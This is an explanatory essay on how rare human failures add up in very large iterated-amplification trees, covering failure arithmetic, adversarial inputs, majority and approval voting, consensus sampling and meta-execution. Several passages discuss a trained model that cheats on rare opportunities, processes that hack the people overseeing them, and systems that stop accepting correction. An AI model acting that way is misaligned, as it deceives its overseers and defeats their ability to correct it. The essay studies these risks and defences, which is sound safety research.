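# Rare Human Failures in Very Large Amplification Trees

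## Trees of human consultations and the arithmetic of rare failures

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to answer questions that no single person could answer or check. It is based on the idea of a very large tree of short consultations. In each consultation, one careful person, or a model that imitates that person, receives a question, may pass parts of it to further copies of the same person, and returns an answer to whoever asked. The top consultation, called the root, answers the original question. A hard question might require billions of consultations. With that many, even a person who almost never makes a mistake would make one somewhere in the tree, and researchers disagree about whether that ruins the final answer.

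### Why anyone would want such a tree

Engineers need a way to score a machine-learning system's output in order to train it. A program can compute the score in a game of Go, and a person can supply the right label for a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a harder class of tasks that lie "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can do these tasks alone or take in enough of what the system sees to judge its work. Developers could judge an economic policy by waiting several years for growth figures, but a system learns very little from feedback that slow. In practice they use a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system that pursues the proxy hard enough may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people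 into giving high ratings.

Amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still break it into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a summary for general readers, uses the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. This task is divided into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Further division leads to questions a person can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The assumption could fail, because some questions may not be divisible in this way.

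### One question, split up

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research non-profit that worked on these schemes, gives the example of a worker who has fifteen minutes per task and is asked "What is 351 × 5019?" The person at the root of the tree could ask for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, sending each question to a separate copy of the person who sees nothing else. The copy with 300 × 5019 asks another copy for 3 × 5019, gets back 15,057, and adds two zeros. The person at the root then adds the three answers, 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and returns 1,761,669 without anyone in the tree having done the long multiplication.

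The copy computing 50 × 5019 might swap two digits and return 250,590. If the person at the root only adds the results they receive, the final answer is 1,761,309, which is wrong but looks plausible. If they first check that result by halving 501,900, they catch the error.

Paul Christiano, who devised the scheme, named its ideal form HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH a person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine gives the same answers that the person would give with the machine's help. Christiano offered this deliberately circular definition as a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after far more reflection than anyone has time for. Someone who passes every question on unchanged starts a chain that never ends, but the definition works if each subquestion is smaller than the question above it. Ought describes a way to guarantee a finite tree by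 giving every consultation a budget of further consultations, which the person divides among the subquestions. HCH is the case in which the budget has no limit.

### Training a model to stand in for the tree

No one can hire a billion copies of the same person, so iterated amplification works toward the tree one level at a time. A person answers questions with several copies of the current model as assistants, and engineers then train the model to predict the assisted person's answers. This training step is called distillation because it turns a slow process involving a person and several assistants into a fast model that answers in one go. The person then gets copies of the improved model as assistants, and the cycle repeats. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a widely used introduction, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by learning from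 the results of its own search.

At first the model's answers are random, so the model can learn only the answers that the person reaches without help. The person can then use what the model has learned to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers in turn. Christiano and colleagues also train another model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, so that the person does not have to work through every example.

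After nine rounds of amplification and distillation, the model stands in for a tree nine levels deep, although no such tree has ever run and the model may reach its answers quite differently. Distillation does not remove the failures. Suppose the person asks ten subquestions each time, one bad subanswer is enough to spoil the answer, and the model copies the assisted person faithfully. Then each round multiplies a small failure rate by roughly ten, and nine rounds multiply it by roughly a billion, the same as in a literal tree of that depth.

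In the published experiments, Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. This is decent evidence that the training loop can be stable, but it doesn't show how human failures would affect the loop, because the program didn't have the occasional lapses a person has.

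As of late 2026, nobody has run a human tree of anywhere near a billion consultations, and the large AI laboratories have relied mainly on other training methods, such as reinforcement learning on human ratings or on problems whose answers a program can check. Large teams of AI agents that divide up work do exist. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that solved a famous problem about fluid flow. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if every message in the OpenAI project counts as a consultation, which is generous, a tree of a billion would be about 400 times larger. Both teams were also producing proofs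 that a computer can check line by line, which is not possible for the answers to most of the questions that motivate amplification. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into bad results for the whole system.

### How many failures to expect

If every consultation asks *b* subquestions and the tree runs *d* levels below the root, the bottom level contains *b*^*d* consultations. The total number of consultations, *N*, grows at the same rate. With *b* = 10 and *d* = 9, *N* = 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111, and nine tenths of these consultations are on the bottom level. At fifteen minutes per consultation, the whole tree would take about 139,000 years of full-time work. One more level would make the tree ten times as large.

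Let ε be the probability that a single consultation fails. It goes well with probability 1 − ε. If consultations fail independently of one another, two of them both go well with probability (1 − ε)², and all *N* go well with probability (1 − ε)^*N*. Hence

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − ε)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−ε*N*),

where the approximation holds for small ε. The expected number of failures is simply ε*N*. For a round billion consultations the figures are:

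| Failure rate per consultation (ε) | Expected failures in the tree | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The chance of a failure somewhere in the tree depends on the product ε*N*. For a 99% chance of no failures, ε must be about 10⁻¹¹. The failure rate in the top row, one in a million, is already very low for a person. Someone who did nothing but fifteen-minute consultations would complete about 8,000 in a working year, so they could fail only once in 125 years. That would be an astonishing record, but the tree would still contain about a thousand failures.

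The last column of the table assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one person. If the copies tend to fail together, the expected number of failures in the middle column stays the same, but a tree is less likely to contain any failures and contains more on average when it does.

A failure somewhere in the tree does not always produce a wrong answer at the root. In the multiplication example, the swapped digits reached the top only because nobody checked. The formula gives the chance of at least one failure in the tree. The chance of a wrong final answer also depends on what the consultations higher up do with a bad subanswer, which the formula does not include.

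### Mistakes and loss of good faith

A consultation can fail in two ways. The person may make an honest mistake, such as misreading a digit, forgetting a case or believing something false, and pass on a wrong answer while trying to help. The more serious failure is that the person no longer intends to cooperate and stops being "corrigible", Christiano's word for a person or system that is honest, follows instructions and helps others notice and correct mistakes. This might happen because the question contained a threat, or an argument that turned the person against the project.

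Honest mistakes and loss of good faith need separate values of ε. People swap digits at a rate far above 10⁻⁹, so any workable tree has to tolerate many honest mistakes. Loss of good faith is presumably much rarer in a well-chosen person on ordinary questions, but each case is worse. A copy who swapped digits will admit the mistake when asked to check, while a copy who no longer wants to help may defend the wrong number or word the answer to manipulate the reader.

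### Chance failures and bad inputs

A single failure rate also hides how the failures spread over questions. Write θ(x) for the probability that the person fails on the particular question x. Then ε is the average of θ(x) over whatever distribution of questions one has in mind:

ε = E[θ(x)].

Imagine two people who both have an ε of one in a million. The distractible one has θ(x) = 10⁻⁶ on every question. This person's failures are chance failures, caused by lapses of attention, and a fresh attempt at the same question would almost surely succeed. The brittle one has θ(x) = 1 on one question in a million and θ(x) = 0 on the rest. This person fails only on bad inputs, such as a question with a sentence the person always misreads or an unsound argument the person always finds convincing. Over a billion questions from the same distribution, both people produce about a thousand failures, and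 nothing in the table above distinguishes them.

Asking the same question twice distinguishes the distractible person, who fails at random, from the brittle person, who always fails on certain questions. If the two attempts are independent once the question x is fixed, both fail with probability E[θ(x)²], where θ(x) is the chance of failing on x. This is 10⁻¹² for the distractible person, a millionfold improvement on a single try, but still 10⁻⁶ for the brittle person. A majority vote over several attempts therefore nearly eliminates the distractible person's failures but doesn't reduce the brittle person's. Real people fail in both ways, so Christiano treats the remedies as separate problems. Reliability amplification aims to make chance failures rarer, and security amplification aims to make bad inputs harder to find or run into.

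A change in the questions also affects the two people's failure rates differently. Suppose splitting up a hard problem produces the brittle person's bad questions once in a thousand consultations instead of once in a million. The brittle person then fails a million times in the tree instead of the expected thousand, while the distractible person's total stays at a thousand. So a failure rate measured on everyday questions may be a poor guide to the rate inside the tree, and how poor depends on what share of the failures comes from bad questions.

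Disagreement about very large trees is mostly about four quantities: how often a single consultation fails, how much the questions deep in the tree differ from ordinary ones, how strongly failures correlate across copies, and how likely one wrong answer is to propagate to the root.

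## The case that scale makes failure near-certain

In a large enough tree something will go wrong somewhere. A pessimist has to show more than that, namely that the final answer will be bad. In its strongest form the argument goes like this:

1. Every person has some bad inputs: questions or messages that would reliably make them stop cooperating.
2. A tree for a hard problem contains billions of consultations.
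3. The work leads people in the tree to questions that nobody has ever met, so their good record on ordinary questions is little comfort.
4. A person who has stopped cooperating can mislead whoever reads their answer, and the damage can travel from there to the root.
5. Therefore a naive tree, meaning one without added safeguards, will almost certainly give a bad final answer.

The argument is about bad inputs because, unlike chance failures, they defeat every copy of the person who receives them. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* calls such an input an "attack", even if nobody intended it.

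### Whether such inputs exist

In 2022 David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, wrote a detailed defence of premise 1, that everyone has bad inputs. Udell calls a question adversarial if it would change a person's goals so much that they no longer answer in good faith. Udell argues that such questions exist, but does not address how common they are.

Political books and speeches have persuaded many people to drop their old aims and work for a new cause, sometimes at terrible cost. Udell doesn't think this is a serious danger for a tree, since whoever sets it up can choose a level-headed person, warn them in advance and have them work in a sober, professional frame of mind. Short questions also help, because it is much harder to make a convincing case for a worldview in 280 characters than in a manifesto, although Udell doesn't say it is impossible.

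Threats are more worrying. Suppose someone in the tree runs a theorem prover on a formal model of the world to look for unexpected consequences. The program returns a valid proof that, unless the person acts in a certain way, many simulated copies of them will be tortured forever. The person looks for a mistake and can't find one. Udell expects most people would give in. Intelligence and forewarning don't help, because the proof is assumed to be sound. Nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this kind, which Udell takes as evidence that they are rare among the ideas people have explored. There may still be some among ideas people haven't explored.

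The most general version of the case includes inputs that make no sense. Nearly all strings of 280 characters are gibberish, and most of the ideas that the remaining strings express have never occurred to anyone. Some of the gibberish might affect a reader the way flashing lights can set off a seizure, since natural selection produced the human brain without any check for security holes. People have considered only a tiny fraction of possible ideas, and Udell thinks it would be remarkable if that fraction included all the most powerful inputs.

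This is a good argument for premise 1, which was probably plausible without it. It would be surprising if no input could make a person turn on their colleagues. A real project would probably replace the single person with a team that has software and outside advisers. That team would be immune to many things that would fool one individual, but almost certainly not to everything.

### From existence to frequency

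We can't infer from this how often the people in a tree would run into such an input. Even with only lower-case letters and spaces, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 280 characters. Suppose that 10³⁸⁰ of them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would turn a given person against the project. If each of a billion consultations received a string at random, the chance that any would get a bad one would still be less than one in a hundred billion.

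Real questions aren't random strings, which can make failure more or less likely. A person might have just one bad input in the whole space, but if the problem leads straight to it, the tree will contain it every time. The number of bad inputs is therefore a poor measure of the risk, which depends on the share of bad inputs among the questions that people in the tree actually receive.

The size of the tree doesn't settle this either. Premise 2, that there are billions of consultations, is close to true by definition, since the worry is about trees of that size. But a tree of a billion consultations will meet at least one bad input on average only if bad inputs make up at least a billionth of its questions, and neither premise 1 nor premise 2 establishes that they do.

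The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, that the work leads to questions nobody has faced before. Udell supports this premise with a comparison to medical imaging. A model learns to spot bone tumours in X-rays from a single hospital, whose machine gives every image a slight tint. If the model relies on some detail of that tint, it may call every image healthy when used at a hospital with a different machine. Similarly, people formed their habits of judgement on the questions that come up in human lives, and a tree that does the equivalent of thousands of years of thinking will go well beyond those questions.

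The comparison shows that a good record can stop predicting performance, but not that the person will fail. A model that had learned what tumours look like would do well at the second hospital. Much of what is new in a tree is also as harmless as asking for 48,271 × 5,019, which possibly nobody has ever done. The pessimist's argument requires at least roughly one in a billion unfamiliar questions to be dangerous, and their unfamiliarity doesn't show that. Whether questions get stranger deeper in the tree is a separate and partly empirical question.

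Christiano guesses at the rate in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines a person who means no harm picking questions at random for a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who has heard about every danger anyone can think of. Half the time, the person picks a question that came up while someone was answering another question, so the sample is at least a little like the contents of a tree. Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ such questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and isn't sure where in between attacks would begin to appear.

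A billion is only ten times the number that Christiano feels safe with. These estimates are hunches, and the uncertainty spans twenty-two orders of magnitude, so we know very little about the number on which the conclusion depends. Still, they show that someone can consistently believe that bad inputs exist and expect a tree of a billion consultations to miss them all.

### Accident and search

People in the tree might come across a bad input by accident. Some process inside the tree might also be searching for one, or for something that a bad input would provide. Udell thinks the search is much more dangerous, and compares the two cases to changing one's politics through reading. Someone who reads library books at random may eventually find one that converts them, but the same number of books is far more likely to convert them if a committed recruiter chooses the books.

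A careful person might let a recruiter into the tree without noticing. Any researcher might want the theorem prover in Udell's example, or a program that searches every possible model of some data for the one that fits best. Such a program examines candidates that no human would have thought of and returns the ones that score highest. If one way to score highly is to influence the person who reads the output, the search may find it. The long record of human thought contains few inputs that influence people in this way, but that is no evidence about what such a program would find. Udell's remedies, discussed in later sections, therefore begin with a rule against open-ended searches.

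Christiano suspects that even a weak search, with "a little bit of selection pressure", would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. A billion questions chosen this way would be about as dangerous as ten billion to a trillion chosen at random, which is well into the range where he has no firm opinion. A strong search could be even more dangerous, but nobody has tried to estimate by how much.

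The search can also start without anyone intending it. People in a large group pick up phrases, arguments and ways of working from one another, and some of these spread better than others. Christiano warns that this is a form of selection, and that the patterns that spread best could work against the group's purpose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing pessimist about AI, pressed the point hardest, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). The tree as a whole is meant to be much more intelligent than any person in it. If it comes to contain a process that is much more intelligent than the people and works to win their approval, Yudkowsky would expect that process to hack them, since people who each work for a single day "are not secure systems". The share of bad inputs among natural questions would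 then hardly matter, because the process would be creating bad inputs itself.

In a reply included in Yudkowsky's text, Christiano concedes that if the people in the tree set up a process that optimises for the wrong thing, then "we're back to square one", however decent they are. But Christiano doesn't accept that size alone causes this. In his view, trouble comes from specific optimisation pressures, and the plan is to start with agents that contain none and combine them in ways that add none. The two disagree about whether a tree can become very capable without running a dangerous search somewhere inside it. Christiano thought small experiments could help to settle this, while Yudkowsky doubted that people working for a day each could get far without in effect running a powerful AI whose workings they don't understand. If Yudkowsky is right, premise 3 is much stronger than it looks, and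 the pessimist's argument doesn't need to rely on accidents at all.

Training, which produces the model that stands in for the person, is also a search. It could produce a model that imitates the person faithfully almost all the time but cheats on rare occasions when cheating is to its advantage. Yudkowsky imagines a tree in which people exchange a quadrillion messages, a billion of which are opportunities to corrupt the output. A model that cheated at one in a million of those opportunities would still give about a thousand fake answers. To catch it, engineers would have to compare its predictions with what real people do. Yudkowsky estimated that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the model would take about seven million comparisons, each taking a person a day. Christiano thought that better mathematics could reduce this to a small, fixed number of comparisons for each dishonest model,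 but he had no worked-out method.

### Messages from outside the tree

The researcher Wei Dai objected to Udell's paper that a ban on dangerous searches inside the tree doesn't prevent searches elsewhere. A rival with a powerful AI could search on their own computers for a message that seems innocuous to anyone who reads it. While working on that message, a person in the tree would write the harmful question themselves and send it to a colleague.

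A long contract shows how this might work. Each clause is harmless by itself, and the whole contract seems harmless to a reader who skims it. Then someone in the tree works out what clauses 3, 41 and 212 imply together, and the result is a threat of the kind Udell describes. A guard who screened the contract at the root would have found nothing wrong, because the threat didn't exist until people in the tree combined the clauses.

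Udell answered that the paper assumed a world in which no AI-assisted adversary had access to the tree. It was meant to cover only what people in the tree might run into, and could avoid, in their own research. That is a large concession. A tree that deals only with pure mathematics might read nothing from outside, but one of OpenAI's examples of a task for amplification was defending a computer network. There, the questions at the bottom of the tree are about lines in a log file, and an intruder can write some of those lines. For tasks like that, the share of bad inputs depends on how hard somebody is trying to cause a failure, so it isn't fixed by the subject matter. Udell's assumption also becomes less plausible as other people gain more capable AI systems.

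### From one consultation to the final answer

Premise 4 also has two readings, one easier to accept than the other. The easier one is that a person who has stopped cooperating *can* mislead the colleague who reads their answer, since they choose the wording and the colleague usually sees nothing else. Limiting the length of answers helps less than one might expect, because a short answer only has to get the reader to ask a follow-up question, and each follow-up is another chance to persuade. But the conclusion needs the harder reading, that the deception *succeeds* fairly reliably at every level between the bad consultation and the root.

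Christiano was among the first to warn about what happens if it does. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, part of a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, gives the numbers behind a warning that Christiano made in 2016. Each decision goes wrong 1% of the time, a better decision combines ten of them, and any single failure spoils the combination. The combination then fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

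which Christiano rounds to 10%. The better decision is more capable than the ones that went into it, and nearly ten times less reliable.

Repeating the step combines ten of these decisions into a still better one and raises the failure rate to 63%. A third step raises it to 99.996%. Christiano points out that even an exponentially small initial failure rate doesn't prevent this, because each tenfold improvement in reliability allows only one more step. Failing once in 10²⁰ decisions, a rate far lower than any human could achieve, would allow about twenty steps.

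These figures depend entirely on the assumption that any single failure spoils the combination. That assumption is too harsh for honest mistakes. It is more plausible for loss of good faith, but no one has shown that it holds even there.

Yudkowsky doubts that people higher up would catch a bad answer, because nobody in the tree can see the whole of what it is doing. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a closed room who follows written rules for handling Chinese characters and produces sensible replies in Chinese without understanding them. Yudkowsky adds that this person couldn't use the replies to order the dish they like. Similarly, good people who each handle a small piece of a calculation may be unable to steer the result or notice that it has gone wrong.

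This makes it more plausible that a corrupted answer would travel far up the tree, at least where the people above it can't follow the subject. It also suggests that a tree could fail without any bad input. In Christiano's example, one person works out what the user wants and another works out which behaviour would best achieve it. Each step is harmless on its own, but together they may produce a system that pursues its own idea of the user's wishes and no longer accepts correction. Making the individual consultations more reliable would not prevent this, because none of them has failed.

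Christiano warns that failures starting in a single consultation could well cascade and be fatal to any plan for building a powerful, trustworthy system out of weak, trustworthy parts, if there is no good way to combine consultations so that failures become rarer. He thinks such a way probably exists for chance failures, because a large group of people who are each reliable enough is very unlikely to contain more than one who has failed.

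## Repeating consultations and voting

In October 2016 Christiano described a way to make chance failures rarer, which he called reliability amplification. It builds on an old engineering technique that John von Neumann analysed for unreliable circuits, in which the same computation is done three times and the majority answer is taken. If three copies of the person work out 50 × 5019 and one swaps two digits, the other two both return 250,950 and outvote the third.

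Most questions worth sending to a tree don't have a single right answer, though. Three honest copies asked how a city should reduce traffic might suggest a toll, a bus line and fewer parking spaces, so no answer has a majority. In an extreme case given by Christiano, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, they can't tell the bad answer from the rest, and no amount of repetition will push the failure rate below 1%. So the copies have to judge one another's answers, which is harder than checking whether they match.

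### Three agents and a vote

Christiano's scheme gives the same question to three agents, who may be people or models that imitate people. They talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of the proposals. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.

Christiano treats each agent as a draw from a mixture. With probability 1 − ε the agent means well, and with probability ε the agent is an adversary. If the draws are independent and ε is 1%, the possibilities are:

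| Bad agents among the three | Formula | Probability at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)³ | 97.03% |
| One | 3ε(1 − ε)² | 2.94% |
| Two or three | 3ε² − 2ε³ | 0.03% |

With no bad agents, any of the proposals will do. With two or three, the bad agents control the vote and the group fails, but this is rare enough to ignore at first. Nearly all the danger is in the middle row, where one agent is bad. If the group picked a proposal at random, the bad one would win a third of the time, and a third of 3ε is ε, so the group would be no more reliable than a single agent. If the two good agents always keep the bad proposal from winning, the group fails only when two or three agents are bad. The failure rate then falls from ε to about 3ε², or from one in a hundred to about one in 3,400 here.

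How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often the good agents recognize a bad proposal. Suppose the good agents always approve each other's proposals, while the bad agent approves only its own. If neither good agent is fooled, the bad proposal gets one vote and loses. If one is fooled, all three proposals get two votes and the bad one wins the tie-break a third of the time. If both are fooled, it wins by three votes to two. When each good agent is fooled 10% of the time, independently of the other, the bad proposal wins 7% of these votes instead of 33%, and the group's failure rate falls to about a fifth of a single agent's. Three such groups, nine agents in total, can then vote among themselves, which lowers the rate to about a twentieth of a single agent's.

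Christiano hoped that any real advantage over chance would be enough. This version of the vote requires a slightly larger advantage, because the bad agent votes tactically and the good agents don't. If the good agents reject the bad proposal less than 59% of the time, the group would do better to pick at random.

The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. A group of three has about a 3ε chance of including at least one bad agent, which is higher than the chance that a single agent is bad. Even if a bad agent's own proposal loses, that agent can influence the choice between the two good agents' proposals. This does little harm if the bad agent is no smarter than the others, because they can favour the better proposal. A much smarter agent could steer the group toward whichever proposal has a flaw the others won't notice. This is less of a worry in a tree made of copies of one person,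 since a copy acting in bad faith is still no smarter than the others.

### What voting has achieved with language models

Voting works very well when a question is small and has one right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without a mistake. A system that errs on 1% of steps would normally go wrong after about a hundred steps. The designers gave each agent one tiny subtask, had agents vote on every subtask, and flagged suspicious answers to reduce errors that several attempts share.

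The arithmetic of majority voting shows why this is possible. At a 1% error rate, a million steps contain about 10,000 errors. If the attempts are independent, a vote among three cuts the expected number of errors to about 300, a vote among seven to about 0.3, and a vote among nine to about 0.01. A few extra attempts per step can therefore offset a very large number of steps. However, the puzzle is an easy case for voting because any two correct agents give the same move, so no agent has to judge whether another's unfamiliar proposal is good.

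Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a way to vote on answers that never match word for word. It relies on the fact that a language model can calculate how likely it was to write any given text. Their algorithm picks one of *k* models at random and takes an answer from it. It then looks up the probability that every model assigns to that answer, and accepts the answer with probability

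(average of the *s* smallest probabilities) / (average of all *k*),

where *s* is the number of models assumed to be safe. If the algorithm rejects *R* answers in a row, it gives up and returns nothing.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third always responds to some request with a program that contains a hidden security hole. If each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing that program, the algorithm accepts it about three times in a million. The algorithm always accepts an answer that all three models are equally likely to give. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a bad output is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models, whatever the others do. The algorithm doesn't require anyone to define a bad output or spot one by reading it.

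This helps less than it seems to in a tree of copies. Three copies of one model assign the same probability to every answer, so the fraction above is always 1 and the algorithm accepts the first answer it draws, even if that answer is bad. It can protect against a bad model among several different ones, but not against an unlucky draw from a single model. Even with different models, Kalai and colleagues warn that harmless ones may have little overlap in what they would write, in which case the algorithm often returns nothing. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the same problem, adds that security weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes a variant that identifies and excludes those models. Missing answers would accumulate in a tree. If a person asks ten subquestions and each has a 5% chance of going unanswered, there is about a 40% chance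 that at least one answer will be missing.

### Plans that survive the loss of an agent

So far the agents have made one decision, but real work is usually a series of decisions. Even a single consultation may involve several, since the person chooses subquestions, reads the answers and then decides what else to ask. The agents can vote again at each step, but this can fail even if all three start out well.

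A group that votes on every step can still end up relying on one agent. For example, three mathematicians, A, B and C, are trying to prove a theorem together. Each has a different strategy and proposes a sensible first step, and the group votes for A's. B and C are then of little use, because they don't know what A was planning and their own strategies start somewhere else. If A goes wrong at the fourth step, neither of them can take over.

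Christiano answers that the agents must agree on a plan as well as a decision. The group must be able to agree on a version of any private idea that a single agent could have used to guide the work. That version must serve the same purpose, and every member must be able to carry on with it. It would also be enough for any two agents to agree on such a plan, provided that the third could arbitrate between them if one later failed.

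If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, a twenty-step project that depends on one agent fails about 2% of the time. If agents share a plan and vote, and the vote always catches a lone bad agent, the project fails about 0.006% of the time. But some good ideas may be hard to share. A mathematician may not be able to explain a hunch about which approach will work in writing that two colleagues can follow, and a group that insists on plans everyone can follow may have to give up its best ones.

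### The race between amplification and voting

Voting also reduces capability. An agent with fifteen minutes who spends five of them criticising other people's proposals has only ten left for the question. Amplification has the opposite effect, making the system more capable and less reliable. For the plan to work, alternating between the two must produce a net gain in both capability and reliability.

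Start with reliability alone. Suppose, as before, that one round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by 10, and that the vote that follows turns a failure rate of ε into 3ε². A full round then turns ε into

3 × (10ε)² = 300ε².

This is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/300. The result on either side of that line is very different:

| | Start at 0.001 | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
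| After two rounds | 0.000027 | 0.27 |
| After three rounds | 0.0000002 | nearly every answer fails |

With voting, a system that starts at one failure in a thousand becomes more reliable each round, at an accelerating rate, but a system that starts at one in a hundred is still useless within three rounds.

In theory, nine rounds would reduce the first system's failure rate to about 10⁻²⁷⁰, but Christiano notes that the reliability of the human and of the training method limits how low the rate can go. If each round of training adds one random failure per 10,000 answers, for example, the failure rate settles slightly above one in 10,000, and more rounds don't improve it. If training adds more than about one failure per 1,200 answers, the rate eventually climbs, whatever its starting value. A steady rate of one in 10,000 is still much better than the cascade Christiano had warned about.

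Voting also reduces capability, but if it squares the failure rate, as in this example, Christiano thinks success is almost guaranteed for a small enough ε. Some fixed number of amplification rounds will more than make up for the capability lost in one vote. Those rounds multiply ε by a fixed amount, and squaring a small enough number more than offsets any fixed multiplier. However, ε may have to be very small. If it takes three rounds of amplification to make up for each vote, the rounds multiply ε by 1,000, and the threshold drops from 1/300 to one in three million.

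When good agents sometimes fail to spot a bad proposal, voting only divides the failure rate by some constant, and the outcome depends on the exchange rate between capability and reliability. Suppose a vote divides the failure rate by *R* and costs an amount of capability Δ, while a round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by *R*′ and adds capability Δ′. Christiano's condition for gaining on both counts is

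Δ′/log *R*′ > Δ/log *R*.

The left side is the capability gained for each tenfold loss of reliability (with logarithms to base 10), and the right side is the capability lost in reversing a tenfold loss. In the earlier example, where each good agent is fooled 10% of the time, a vote divides the failure rate by about 4.8. Three votes divide it by a little over 100, just enough to offset two rounds of amplification that each multiply it by 10. The plan works if three votes remove less capability than two rounds add.

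Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". It is hard to be more precise because nobody has a unit of capability for measuring Δ and Δ′. He did add the vote to the code of ALBA, an early version of the amplification plan, and moved the problem from the list of things that would fail to the list of those that needed improvement.

Voting is less necessary when the model is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to earn high scores from a person. A model trained to imitate the person also copies the person's failures. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the person gets 1% of them wrong, the average score for any action changes by at most 0.01, so reinforcement learning still teaches the model to avoid clearly terrible actions. But training is never perfect, and amplification would multiply any bad decisions the model still makes.

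### Questions on which most attempts fail

When Christiano's proposal reappeared online in 2019, a reader objected that it seemed to assume a small chance of failure on every input. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely, so it makes things worse on a question where the agent usually fails. With a simple majority of three, a 60% failure rate rises to 65%, and a 90% failure rate rises to 97%.

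The extra harm is modest, since one such vote always adds less than ten percentage points to the failure rate on a question. A much bigger problem is that voting does not protect the brittle person from bad inputs. Suppose someone fails by chance on one question in a thousand and also meets one bad input per billion questions. Nine rounds of amplification and voting nearly eliminate the chance failures. But if the three copies ask the same subquestions, they all meet the same bad inputs, and the finished tree is as likely to contain one as it would be without voting.

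Christiano agreed that the scheme needs the assumption. He defines a good agent as one that behaves well on every input, and ε is only the chance of getting a bad agent instead. He treats inputs that reliably defeat a good agent as a problem for security amplification, where his main remedy is to keep each question too small to contain an attack. Repeating consultations helps only to the extent that the copies fail independently.

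The same reader asked why anyone would lose good faith at random, rather than in response to something they had read. Christiano later gave the example that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A well-designed group of copies might reduce that to one day in a billion. Trained models have a more ordinary source of randomness. They usually choose each word partly by chance, and an unlucky run of words can lead to a bad answer.

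Some bad inputs may also behave like chance failures in practice. Suppose a certain phrase would turn any copy against the project, but copies come across it only if they happen to split up the problem in an unusual way. If the copies vary how they split up problems, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the phrase, then the phrase will appear in at least two of three attempts only about three times in a million. Christiano hopes to use voting this way against dangers that arise in the tree by accident. Voting won't work against an attacker who can make the phrase come up in every attempt.

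## Keeping every question small

Voting fails when an attacker can show every copy the same harmful message. Security amplification, which Christiano also proposed in October 2016, is meant to cover that case. He would organise the work so that each copy reads only pieces of a message that are too small to contain an attack.

People don't know what their own bad inputs are, so they can't simply avoid them, and the attacker may be cleverer than anyone in the tree. The method therefore has to protect people from weaknesses that nobody has discovered, without relying on anyone to recognise an attack on sight.

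### Reading a sentence in sealed envelopes

Christiano proposes a method called meta-execution, in which copies of the person send each other short messages that can contain pointers to other messages. A copy who reads "Is [1] larger than [2]?" can't see what either pointer refers to without opening it, and can forward both unopened. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one unit of a fixed budget, perhaps a billion units for the whole computation. A copy who delegates work must hand over part of their own share of the budget.

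Wei Dai asked Christiano how this would work for a twenty-word sentence about children who couldn't sit still. In Christiano's answer, one copy receives the question "What is the meaning of the sentence with list of words [1]?" and doesn't open envelope [1]. It considers every way to cut the sentence in two. One cut separates "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" from the words about sitting still. For each cut, the copy asks others for the plausible meanings of the two parts, and then asks which pairs of meanings make sense together. The meanings also arrive in envelopes, so the copy that combines them might read only that a noun phrase refers to [7] and that a verb phrase gives its subject the property [8].

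People near the bottom of the tree have to look at actual words, but only a few at a time. They might decide whether "at a time" is an idiom, or list facts that relate humans, age and the ocean. One of Christiano's sample answers is that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. A person can give useful answers to such questions without knowing what the answers are for.

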